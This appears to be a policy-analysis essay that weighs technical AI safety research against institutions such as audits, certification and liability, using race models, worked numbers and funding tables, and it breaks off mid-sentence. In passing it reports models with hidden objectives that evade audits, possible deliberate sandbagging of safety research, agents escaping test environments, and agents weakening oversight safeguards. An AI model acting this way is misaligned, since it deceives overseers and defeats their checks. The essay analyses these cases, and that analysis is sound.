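In one of Korzekwa's examples, a researcher wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to replicate faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted the fast ones. Replication rates in the main population eventually rose anyway. Although nobody had designed them to cheat, the surviving organisms had evolved to stop replicating whenever they met the inputs used in the test. Certification could produce a similar result if developers kept adjusting their models until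 one passed.

Anthropic's test incidents are an example of harm during development. Hassabis's review would begin at most 30 days before release, and by then a developer may already have used the model internally for months.

Korzekwa accepts that rules like those for products may still be useful alongside other measures. The objection is weaker for the insulin agent, because doctors can measure its results and it cannot overdose anyone until a hospital connects it to patients. For the frontier model underneath, a management-system certificate could be more useful than it first appears, because it can cover how a company trains, tests and contains unfinished models. The certifier would have to observe that work as it happens, since PIP needed only written procedures and an announced visit to pass.

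## How each kind of effort changes the value of the other

Technical and institutional efforts can make each other more useful. A certifier who watches a training run needs a way to tell whether the model is behaving well or only appearing to, and a researcher who finds one needs somebody with the power to act on the results. In other situations, one kind of effort can replace the other or cancel part of its benefit.

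### Detection and consequences

Suppose, with invented numbers, that auditors catch 20% of unsafe insulin agents, and that hospitals and regulators stop 20% of the agents that auditors catch. Together they keep 4% of unsafe agents away from patients. Inspection research that raised the catch rate to 80% would increase that share to 16%. Enforcement that stopped 80% of the agents caught would also increase it to 16%, and both improvements together would increase it to 64%. The research therefore adds 12 percentage points when enforcement is weak and 48 when it is strong. Economists call such improvements complements, because each raises the value of the other.

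Hidden objectives may almost never be caught, so even a regulator with the power to ban any model would have little evidence to act on. Better methods for looking inside models would help that regulator more than extra legal powers.

Enforcement matters most for safety methods that work but have drawbacks for the developer. One example is training a model to accept failure, which Anthropic left out of the released Claude Mythos 5. Nothing obliged the company to release a less usable model. An insurer or regulator could have insisted on the safer version if it had known that version existed.

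### Spending safety on speed

A developer that adopts a new safety method can choose to take more risk because the method makes each risky act less dangerous. This is called risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds tools for studying competition in AI, cites seat belts and bicycle helmets as cases where it reduces the safety benefit without eliminating it. Competition between AI companies could make the effect stronger.

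In the safety-performance tradeoff model, by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe, a company can build a more capable system if it accepts a higher chance of disaster. A safety breakthrough makes a system of any given capability safer, but it also lets companies push capability further to beat their rivals. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* introduces the model with a puzzle in which researchers share a breakthrough with everyone, yet years later the systems in use are just as risky as before.

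Companies cannot trade extra safety for more capability if they are already near a "performance boundary", where further gains in capability cost too much to be worth pursuing. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety research may help most when companies care little about safety, because such companies are likely to be at the boundary already. More careful companies have held back on capability, so a small safety improvement may tempt them to pursue more of it, and only a large improvement is sure to help.

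A calculation with invented numbers shows the effect for a single developer. It chooses how fast to roll out an insulin agent, v, to maximise

v − v²/2 − hDv

The first two terms are the developer's profit, which rises with speed but by less and less. The hazard, h, is the expected number of disasters per unit of speed, and D is what the developer itself loses in a disaster. The developer's best speed is 1 − hD, or zero if that is negative, so the total risk is h(1 − hD).

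With D = 1, a method that cuts the hazard from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the developer's speed from 0.2 to 0.5, and the risk rises from 0.16 to 0.25. A method that cuts the hazard to 0.1 raises the speed to 0.9 but lowers the risk to 0.09. Starting from a hazard of 0.8, research makes patients safer only if it brings the hazard below 0.2.

Institutions can change the result by limiting the developer's speed or changing how much it loses in a disaster.

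| Hazard | Risk with D = 1 | Risk with D = 1 and speed capped at 0.2 | Risk with D = 1.5 | Risk with D = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.095 |

The cap and the research are complements because the cap, which might limit how many hospitals can adopt the agent each month, keeps the developer from offsetting the extra safety with faster deployment. Every cut in hazard therefore lowers the risk in proportion.

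Greater liability, which raises D to 1.5, lowers the risk in every row, but the developer still speeds up when the hazard falls. It stays out of the market at a hazard of 0.8, so the first breakthrough raises the risk from zero to 0.125 by bringing it in. A developer with little to lose (D = 0.5) was already going fast, so both breakthroughs reduce its risk.

The faster rollout is worth its higher risk if D covers all the harm and the developer's profit matches the benefit to society. But if society loses 3 in a disaster while the developer still loses only 1, the net benefit to society falls from −0.30 to −0.375 after the first breakthrough, then rises to 0.225 after the second.

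Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely that a safety improvement would raise total risk in practice. In the group's model, this happens only if the improvement works equally well at every level of performance and a particular rule determines who wins the competition. The calculation above makes the first assumption, because the hazard falls by the same proportion at every speed. It shows that total risk can rise, but a partial loss of the benefit is more likely.

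### What rivals add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. Precautions run from 0 to 1, and a winner with precautions of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Capabilities run from 0 to μ. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival that avoids disaster, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

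If nobody knows any team's capability, each of n teams chooses a precaution level of μ/(en), capped at 1, where μ is the highest possible capability and e is enmity, or how much each team minds losing to another. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving enmity would lead two teams to take every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour anything that reduces enmity, such as joint projects or shared discoveries.

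The model leaves out safety research, but it is easy to add. Research that halves how much each precaution slows a team down has the same effect as doubling μ. For the two teams with e = 1, the chance of disaster then falls from 50% to zero. If they know each other's capabilities, it falls from 67% to 42%. Research that makes precautions less of a delay can therefore greatly reduce risk even between fierce rivals, because they gain less by skipping them.

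Technical progress can also change whether a policy helps. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competing developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. In the model, a 1% gain in performance lowers the odds of a safe outcome by θ%. Raising the price of computing power makes identical developers safer only if θ is greater than α/β, where α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to computing power. If the two respond equally, the threshold is θ = 1. In that case, research that lowered θ from above 1 to below 1 would make a tax on computing power harmful instead of helpful. Jensen and colleagues tested this result with a numerical solver at many parameter values but did not prove it in general.

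### A race in numbers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies in the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe caused by any of them would wipe out all three businesses, and arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable, while 5% always goes to safety.

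Racing companies spend 50% on capability research and complete the period in 18 months. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would lengthen it to 69 months. The table shows the chance of catastrophe.

| Safety work | Racing | Common rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 75% | 5.8% |
| Safety research 25% more productive | 66% | 4.9% |
| Every company spends 25% of its computing power on safety | 54% | 4.1% |

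In this model, more productive safety research would have lowered the racing risk to 63% if the companies had kept to their old speed. Instead, they speed up, and this risk compensation cancels about a quarter of the reduction, or up to 34% for larger improvements.

The common rule also reduces the benefit of safety research. The same 25% improvement lowers risk by 9 percentage points in the race but by only about 1 point under the rule. Here the two kinds of effort are partly substitutes, unlike detection and enforcement. However, the rule nearly halts capability research, cutting it from 50% of computing power to 0.06%. A rule that delayed the companies by at most 12 months would leave a 47% risk, not much lower than the 54% from a fivefold safety budget. A government that could secure only a short delay would therefore still have good reason to fund safety research.

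Gan applies the model to the White House accord, which promises audits but puts no limit on speed. Each company would gain as much as before from speeding up, so the accord would not slow the race. Its audits could still reduce risk if they led companies to do more safety work, but even the fivefold budget leaves the risk above one half. Gan does not model the audits, so this result does not account for the possibility that an auditor persuades a company to cancel a dangerous release.

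The percentages are illustrative. Gan took the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend 50% on capability research. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule removes 21 percentage points instead of 69. The companies' objective also leaves out the benefits customers would get from faster progress, and the model has no foreign rivals.

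Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the same resources are split among more firms, the firms spend less on safety and more on speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects to be worse off if it reaches artificial general intelligence. A merger could therefore have some of the same effect as a safety rule, which makes it harder for competition authorities to decide whether to block it.

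### When safety research makes restraint easier

Safety research can also discourage racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms, each with a top speed of 1, and a safety threshold that advances at a steady rate, g. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold, but if either goes above it, a disaster may end both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed or "pace" themselves by advancing along the threshold together.

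A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Suppose the hazard above the threshold is constant. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which neither firm can gain by acting differently on its own.

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
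- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and a hazard of 0.3, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 if safety advances at half the firms' top speed, so the firms race. If safety advances at nine-tenths of top speed, the cutoffs are 0.1 and 0.2, so the firms pace, because restraint now slows them by only a tenth. If the danger instead grows gradually above the threshold, racing may remain an equilibrium however fast safety advances.

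The insulin calculation gave the opposite result because it assumed that research made each step less dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, reducing the danger above the threshold also favours racing, whereas moving the threshold forward favours restraint. A better emergency shutdown might reduce the danger above the threshold by limiting the damage from a model that nobody understands. A method for establishing that a stronger model is safe before anyone trains it would move the threshold forward. Real projects will often do some of both, so a funder should ask which effect is larger.

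### Can rivals see each other?

In the same model, a firm that develops in secret can build a lead before its rival notices and responds. In the middle range of hazards, restraint can therefore last only if the rival discovers secret development soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay by tracking unreleased models. This would be another case of complements, since safety research reduces what a firm gives up by holding back, and evaluators make it easier to see whether it is doing so.

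But rivals need to learn what the evaluators see, and Anthropic redacted parts of METR's findings to prevent that. A company might be able to publish how capable its internal models are without explaining how it built them.

Greater visibility into rivals can also increase risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are always safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own, because a leader who knows that a rival is close cuts its precautions. *Information Hazards in AI Races* finds opposing effects, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can stop only once and are not sure that their rival is rational. At intermediate levels of trust, detecting sooner whether a rival has stopped can at first make stopping harder, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has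 stopped. Very fast detection makes stopping possible again. Publishing more about capabilities is therefore safest alongside an agreement on how companies will respond to the information.

### Does safety research help reckless developers?

Some advocates of AI policy work go further and argue that strong technical research with weak enforcement produces the most reckless leader of all. Their argument has four premises:

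1. Developers with more capable AI improve it faster.
2. Cautious developers move more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without enforcement, cautious developers adopt new safety methods and reckless ones do not.

If all four hold, each new safety method slows the cautious developers, the reckless ones pull ahead, and their lead grows.

Premise 1 is plausible, since better models attract investment and can help with research. But these advantages go to whoever is ahead, including a cautious developer. A lead may also make caution easier. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people competed in pairs. In each round, players chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more but raised their own risk of a setback. Players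 tended to choose the unsafe option more often when they had fallen behind or when their opponent had just chosen it. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. The researchers had not planned the analysis of who was behind, and behaviour in a game with small payments is weak evidence of how companies behave, so the result is better treated as a hypothesis to test than as a finding about AI developers.

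Whether premise 2 holds depends on the safety method. Months of extra testing slow a developer down, but a method that makes a model more reliable may win customers. Jensen and colleagues note that the conflict between safety and performance can disappear when only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars.

Premise 3 is nearly true by definition, although a careless developer with a weak model may be less dangerous than a careful one with a strong model.

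The argument depends mainly on premise 4. This premise is most convincing for research that uncovers a danger without offering an easy remedy, because only developers who already care about safety will respond by slowing down.

Even if the premises hold, the conclusion depends on how much speed the cautious developer loses. In an example with invented numbers, only the winner of the race can cause a catastrophe. The chance of one is 10% if the cautious developer wins and 30% if the reckless one does, and each wins half the time, so the total risk is 20%. A new method halves the cautious developer's risk but slows it down. The total risk rises to 22.5% if the cautious developer's chance of winning falls to 30%, but drops to about 19% if that chance falls only to 45%. In this example, the method raises the total risk only if it lowers the cautious developer's chance of winning by more than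 10 percentage points.

Gan's model gives some reason to doubt the pessimistic version. If one of the three companies slows to the level of the common rule, its rivals also cut their capability research, from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. With a smaller prize, however, rivals could respond to a little restraint by speeding up. The model also leaves out the effect that premise 1 requires, in which a lead helps a company get further ahead.

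Helping the cautious developer directly can also backfire. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rival can make a disaster more likely, because the rival cuts corners to keep up. A very large subsidy avoids this by leaving the rival unable to compete, but few funders could afford one for a frontier developer.

### Cheap methods and weak rules

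One reply to premise 4 is that reckless developers will adopt a safety method if it isn't too burdensome. Even partial adoption would help. In the example where the total risk rose to 22.5%, it would fall to 19% if the reckless developer used a weaker version that cut its own risk from 30% to 25%. This favours research that makes known methods less burdensome, which may look less impressive than developing a new one. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* cautions that how much a safety measure reduces a system's usefulness is an important predictor of whether it is politically feasible, but might not be the main one. A method that imposes little burden may still fail because nobody inside the company has the authority to insist on it.

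Another reply is that institutions can make developers less careful. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a supplier that adapts it for a particular use. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product.

The simplest version of their model shows how a rule can backfire. Suppose each company earns an amount equal to the product's final safety, minus the square of the safety it added itself.

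| Rule | Developer adds | Supplier adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Supplier's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Finished product must reach 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Developer's model must reach 0.6 and finished product 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Under the weak rule, the developer stops working on safety because the law obliges the supplier to make up the difference. The product is then less safe than it would be with no rule. When the rule covers both companies, each can count on the other's contribution, so safety and both companies' profits rise. Laufer and colleagues find the same kinds of result in a fuller version of the model, where the companies also invest in performance and bargain over the revenue.

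The model assumes that a regulator can measure safety and punish every violation. Real regulators would struggle even to know where to set the minimum. In this example, any requirement between 0.75 and 1.0 that applied only to the finished product would make it less safe, and a cautious regulator could easily choose one by setting the legal minimum slightly below current practice. Avoiding that mistake would require tests good enough to measure how safe the developer's AI model already is.

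## Where the next researcher or dollar does most

Better tests would make a safety law work better, but money spent on tests is not available for enforcement. A funder with $1 million to give needs an estimate of marginal value, the good done by one more unit of money or labour given what others already spend. The usual estimate multiplies four quantities:

- Scale: how much good it would do to solve the whole problem.
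- Tractability: how much of the problem a given percentage increase in effort would solve.
- Neglectedness: how large a percentage increase one more person or dollar provides. An eleventh worker adds 10% to a team of ten, and a hundred-and-first adds 1% to a team of a hundred.
- Additionality: the share of the work that nobody would have done otherwise.

A small field may gain little from one more hire if a company was about to pay for the same work.

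### How many people work on each

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the best available headcount, estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on non-technical AI safety. The technical workforce had been growing by about 21% a year and the non-technical workforce by about 30%. Extrapolating those rates gives roughly 730 and 650 people in 2026.

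Both estimates are probably too low. McAleese looked at organisations' staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made an intuitive guess for each one. One reader thought the analysis had missed dozens of organisations. The analysis also leaves out company engineers who spend only part of their time on safety.

The figure of 500 non-technical workers is a poor measure of the institutional programme because it covers everyone in AI policy, governance and advocacy, including people who brief legislators about extinction risk. It also probably leaves out some relevant workers, such as underwriters who price AI risk for ordinary insurers. McAleese gives no separate figure for auditing, liability and certification. Since only a handful of specialist organisations audit frontier AI, a reasonable guess is that several dozen of the 500 work mainly in these three areas.

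### Where the money comes from

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, lists the main charitable funders. Many of its figures are best guesses based on public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
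| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | About $32 million | $138 million |

These add up to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. The totals include some money twice because some funders give through others. Coefficient's $1 billion also covers catastrophic risks other than AI. The totals exclude spending by companies and governments.

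The bulletin doesn't divide the money between the two programmes. Coefficient committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (bringing people into the field and supporting them). The clearest sum for institutional work is a Survival and Flourishing Fund prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting independently supervised inspections in which frontier developers check one another's security. The full $20 million is about 1% of the 2026 total.

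Much more money may be coming. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until next spring. Olson (2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*) expects the Anthropic and OpenAI listings to create the world's largest charities.

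Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American giving if both companies listed. Most of that would probably go to other causes, but 5% would be $2 billion, more than all the funders in the table expect to give in 2026. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on their share prices. An evaluator whose donors hold AI shares also has a milder version of the problem auditors have when they are paid by the companies they audit. Some funders try to avoid this. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and Coefficient by default gives away its stakes in the AI companies it invests in.

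### A worked comparison

Suppose that returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of a field's workforce does the same amount of good. The good done by both fields is then

V = a ln T + b ln I

where T and I are the numbers of technical and institutional workers, and a and b measure how much each field matters. One more person adds about a/T or b/I. If the fields matter equally, McAleese's figures give 1/600 for a technical hire and 1/500 for an institutional one, so the institutional hire is worth 1.2 times as much.

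If companies would have done 70% of the technical hire's work anyway, only the other 30% counts, and the technical hire is worth 0.3/600, or 1/2,000. The institutional hire would then be worth four times as much as the technical hire.

| Assumptions | Value of an institutional hire, with a technical hire as 1 |
| --- | --- |
| Fields matter equally, all work is additional | 1.2 |
| Companies would have done 70% of the technical work | 4 |
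| The same, and others would have done 75% of the institutional work | 1 |
| The same 70%, but technical work matters five times as much | 0.8 |
| The same 70%, but 2,500 people do institutional work | 0.8 |
| The same 70%, but only 50 people do institutional work | 40 |

Changing who counts as part of the institutional workforce can easily reverse the answer. Including the world's standards bodies, insurers and regulators could push that workforce past 2,500, though few of them work on frontier AI. Counting only specialists in auditing, liability and certification gives the very high figure in the last row, but it is then harder to believe that such a narrow field matters as much as all technical research.

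The 70% is an invented figure, and it has to apply to the new hire's own work. Companies could do 70% of all technical safety research and still have no interest in a particular project, and then the discount for that project would be zero.

The ratio between the two hires would be the same if each kind of work depended on the other and the good done were the product of the two efforts, Tᵃ × Iᵇ. Gaps in the work would change the ratio more. For example, a certification chain with standards but no accredited certifiers protects nobody, so the first certifier could be worth far more than the formula implies, and the tenth person writing standards far less.

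### What companies would have paid for anyway

An argument from September 2026 implies that for some projects even 70% is too low. A company has commercial reasons to make its models safe, because accidents lead to lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. It therefore spends on safety until another dollar would earn more by making models more capable.

Suppose a company reaches that point at $100 million. If a philanthropist pays $20 million for similar work that the company can use, the company needs to spend only $80 million. The total is still $100 million, and the company has $20 million more for capability research. This is crowding out, where added funding replaces work someone else would have done. If the philanthropist instead buys something the company has no commercial reason to want, the full $20 million is additional.

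Companies seem to respond to such incentives. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that contributions to safety and alignment work at OpenAI rose 77% between January and September, the largest absolute rise of any research area the company tracked. OpenAI attributed the rise partly to the breach, and also to new hires and staff who moved into safety work. The number of contributions is only a proxy for effort, and most of the period came before the breach.

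But higher spending on safety in general does not guarantee work on the worst risks. The Financial Times reported that, in the same month as the incident, OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the report is right, a philanthropist who funded similar assessments elsewhere would not have been paying for work that OpenAI was sure to do anyway.

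*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability and found that companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release. They paid less attention to problems that appear once people are using the models, such as bias. Papers are an imperfect guide to spending, since companies keep some research private. Still, an outside grant for ordinary pre-release testing is more likely to duplicate company work than one for tracking dosing errors across hospitals.

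The argument also assumes that it doesn't matter who does the work, which is wrong for audits. After the July breach, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a non-profit that Coefficient funds, to help investigate. OpenAI could have paid its own staff to do the whole investigation, but outsiders would have had less reason to believe the findings. Outside research can also increase what a company spends. If a $20 million study leads hospitals to stop buying models with a certain fault, the company may decide that spending $130 million on safety is now worthwhile.

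### Warning signs and political will

In the September argument, safety effort works like a thermostat. Visible incidents worry companies and governments, which then do more about safety. Incidents become rarer, people worry less, and the effort falls. On this view, research that only prevents visible incidents replaces work that the incidents would have prompted, and may weaken the political will for stronger measures.

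Incidents do prompt action. After the July breach, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. In November, EconoTimes reported that California had sued the company over at least 80 cases of agents escaping their test environments. There is much less evidence that action fades when the fear does. New laws and monitoring systems can outlast the fear that produced them, as they have in aviation, where people still work hard to prevent crashes even though crashes are rare.

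The argument is useful as advice to funders to avoid paying for work that companies are about to do themselves. It does not justify holding back a working safeguard so that more incidents happen. Nobody can choose how large an incident will be, and one big enough to make a legislature act may injure many people. Evaluators can also provide warnings without the injuries by publishing what they find.

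It suggests supporting policy advocacy and research on how to verify treaties. Advocacy has its own version of crowding out, because technology companies can respond to a well-funded campaign by spending more on lobbying. That would reduce the campaign's value, though the extra lobbying would cost the companies money and might not cancel all of that value.

### Better methods or a bigger safety budget

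Redwood's safety-usefulness model gives another way to compare the two programmes. In the model, a developer will sacrifice only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. Suppose it will give up 10 units of usefulness, and its best methods yield 2 units of safety for each one, for a total of 20. Technical research that makes the methods 10% more efficient raises this to 22, and so does pressure that makes the developer willing to give up 11 units. A funder would then compare what each 10% increase costs.

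The model assumes that the developer spends its safety budget on whatever works best. This is plausible for a careful company in a hurry, or one whose safety staff are bargaining with management, but less so when the pressure comes from a regulator or the public, because the company then has reason to choose whatever satisfies them. For example, a supplier might have a tired clinician approve every insulin dose, which a regulator can easily see, and neglect a better safeguard hidden inside the AI model.

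Methods that outsiders can check are worth more in that situation, even if somewhat less efficient. One candidate is AI control, which means safeguards designed to work even if the model tries to get around them. A tester can play the hostile model and see whether the safeguards work.

### Methods first or institutions first

The best argument for putting technical work first is that no institution can certify what nobody can build or measure. Hidden objectives are the clearest case, since no audit can yet rule them out. Measurement may also be getting harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), a November report from METR, finds that models' abilities in AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Another argument is that a good method can spread to every company and country, whereas an American law mainly binds companies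 that operate in America.

This is a strong argument for research on hidden objectives and measurement. It is much weaker for methods that companies already have but don't use, such as the training to accept failure that the released Claude Mythos 5 lacked. Average accuracy is also likely to improve as models become more capable, so it needs little charitable funding.

The case for putting institutions first starts from these unused methods. The research group Rethink Priorities commissioned Michael Dickens to review neglected work in AI safety, and his review covers 34 areas and 77 organisations. Its executive summary gives a quick estimate that implementation, meaning turning research into laws and company practice, gets less than 10% as much funding as research. Dickens also cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. If research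 and implementation mattered equally and had logarithmic returns, another dollar would do more than ten times as much good in implementation as in research.

Institutions are also slow to build, as with Europe's long-delayed AI standards. If a government waits for reliable methods before training inspectors, it may have nobody to use those methods when they are ready.

Dickens acknowledges having no background in policy, spending three months on the review, and assuming that misaligned AI could cause human extinction. Dickens also made no serious attempt to measure how funding is split between research and policy. In the review, "implementation" mostly means drafting legislation and persuading people to pass it, so the figures do not show how neglected auditing is. A successful campaign for compulsory audits would create demand for auditors, but someone would still have to train them.

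### Research that serves both

Research on auditability makes it easier for outsiders, and often developers too, to check a model. It includes ways to examine a model without copying its weights, records that a company cannot secretly alter, and tests that a model cannot recognise as tests.

A project that serves both fields is the better choice only if it contributes enough to each. In the worked comparison, someone who contributes half a person's work to each field adds 0.5/600 + 0.5/500, or about 0.0018, even if all the work is additional, while a full-time institutional worker adds 0.0020. But if one piece of research is as useful to each field as a full-time specialist there, it adds 1/600 + 1/500, or about 0.0037, 83% more than the institutional worker.

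The best projects of this kind would be ones that AI companies are unlikely to plan themselves. A developer gains from finding its own faults but has less reason to help outsiders find them, so more of the work that helps outsiders would probably not happen otherwise. An interpretability tool may qualify if an auditor can use it without trusting the developer, but probably doesn't if it works only with the developer's private data and help.

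### Slowing down before either

Some people would slow AI development before expanding either programme. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). His reason was that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep going at full speed (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*).

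A one-year delay would give the 1,100 people working on safety another 1,100 person-years of work before the most dangerous models arrive. If 100 of them spent a year campaigning for that delay instead of doing their usual work, they would need about a 9% chance of success to make up for the lost work, since 9% of 1,100 is about 100. This calculation treats all safety work as equally useful and ignores the benefits that a delay might postpone, such as better insulin dosing. Dickens, who favours a moratorium on frontier development, replies that even decades of lost benefits would matter much less than a meaningful reduction in the risk of extinction. That depends on how likely extinction is and how much weight future generations deserve.

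A narrow restriction may not slow a company much. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company moved its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for one type of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models, so the total hardly changed, though the restriction may still have made Astra safer.

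A broader slowdown needs a measurable limit, such as the computing power used in a training run, and someone to check that companies comply with it. Some technical and institutional work therefore has to come before a slowdown, or at least alongside it. Research on verification would be useful even if no slowdown is ever agreed.

### When AI does the research

OpenAI's second report called *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often its coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes gives the main results.

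| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the figures do not isolate gains in ability. Success also varies greatly by type of work. Between August and mid-October, the success rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

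Whether this makes another technical researcher less valuable depends on whether agents multiply people's work or replace it. If agents triple every technical researcher's output, including the new one's, the new researcher still adds 1/600 to the field's total. If agents instead do the work of 1,200 more researchers, however many people the field hires, a new person working without agents adds 1/1,800. An institutional hire would then be worth 3.6 times as much as a technical one, even before any discount for what companies would have done anyway.

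Agents currently seem to do some of each. In OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. Based on the October figures, agents seem to need people less often, though the company changed its method between the reports.

Automation also changes what outside researchers need. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Few non-profits could spend that much on every researcher. A grant for computing power may now help some of them more than a grant for another salary.

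OpenAI hopes that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher, but does not assume that safety will keep pace. The same tools also speed up work on capabilities. Checking the results is another problem, because a model with a hidden objective might do poor safety research on purpose. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. As AI makes research easier to produce, people and methods that can tell good results from bad ones become more valuable.

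Institutions can use agents too. For example, an auditor could have an agent read a year of training logs, ideally one that the audited company did not build. But an agent cannot hold a licence, be sued or order a company to stop, so automation is likely to ease the shortage of programmers at laboratories sooner than the shortage of people with authority at institutions.

### Who is asking

A philanthropist should usually start with work that companies have little reason to fund and that loses its value if they do. Independent evaluators and auditability research fit this best, followed by technical research on problems too distant or too unprofitable for companies. Multi-year grants would protect evaluators if AI shares fall. Donors may also need to pay for people to choose the grants. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to give $250 million this year, but could find only three named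 staff there working on AI safety and related risks.

An AI company has the models, training records and computing power, so its next dollar probably does most in technical safety work that outsiders cannot do, starting with known safeguards it has left out because they make its products less convenient. Giving auditors better access is also a good use of its effort, since this costs little compared with training a model and nobody else can provide it.

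Governments can do things that charities can't, such as give inspectors a right of entry and punish false statements. If a government has safety rules but few people to enforce them, hiring inspectors is likely to do more good than another research grant. If it has capable inspectors but no reliable tests, the money should go to measurement. Governments can also fund research that no single company would pay for because the benefits are too widely shared.

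For a job seeker, personal fit can outweigh everything in the table of assumptions. Someone who would be five times as productive in interpretability as in insurance law should choose interpretability even if the average institutional hire is worth four times as much. Their impact also depends on how much better they would be than the next candidate. By one estimate from spring 2026, research fellowships would produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates that year, several times the number of technical workers McAleese counted, while experienced people who could supervise them were scarce. A new graduate who gets a popular research post may therefore add little. A senior engineer who can manage a team, or a lawyer who understands how models are tested, would be much harder to replace.

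## How each kind of effort fails when capabilities rise quickly

Funders expect several years of use from a new test or inspectorate. If AI capabilities rise quickly, the test may soon miss faults it used to find, and the inspectors may still be working on models that hardly anyone uses.

### Keeping capability within the safe range

*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) distinguishes a developer's capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built or used so far, from its safety range, which extends up to the most powerful AI it could build and use safely. Development is safe while the frontier stays inside the range. Carlsmith's main concern is people losing control of AI, but the framework also applies to smaller dangers, such as an insulin agent that overdoses patients.

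Three factors decide whether the frontier stays inside:

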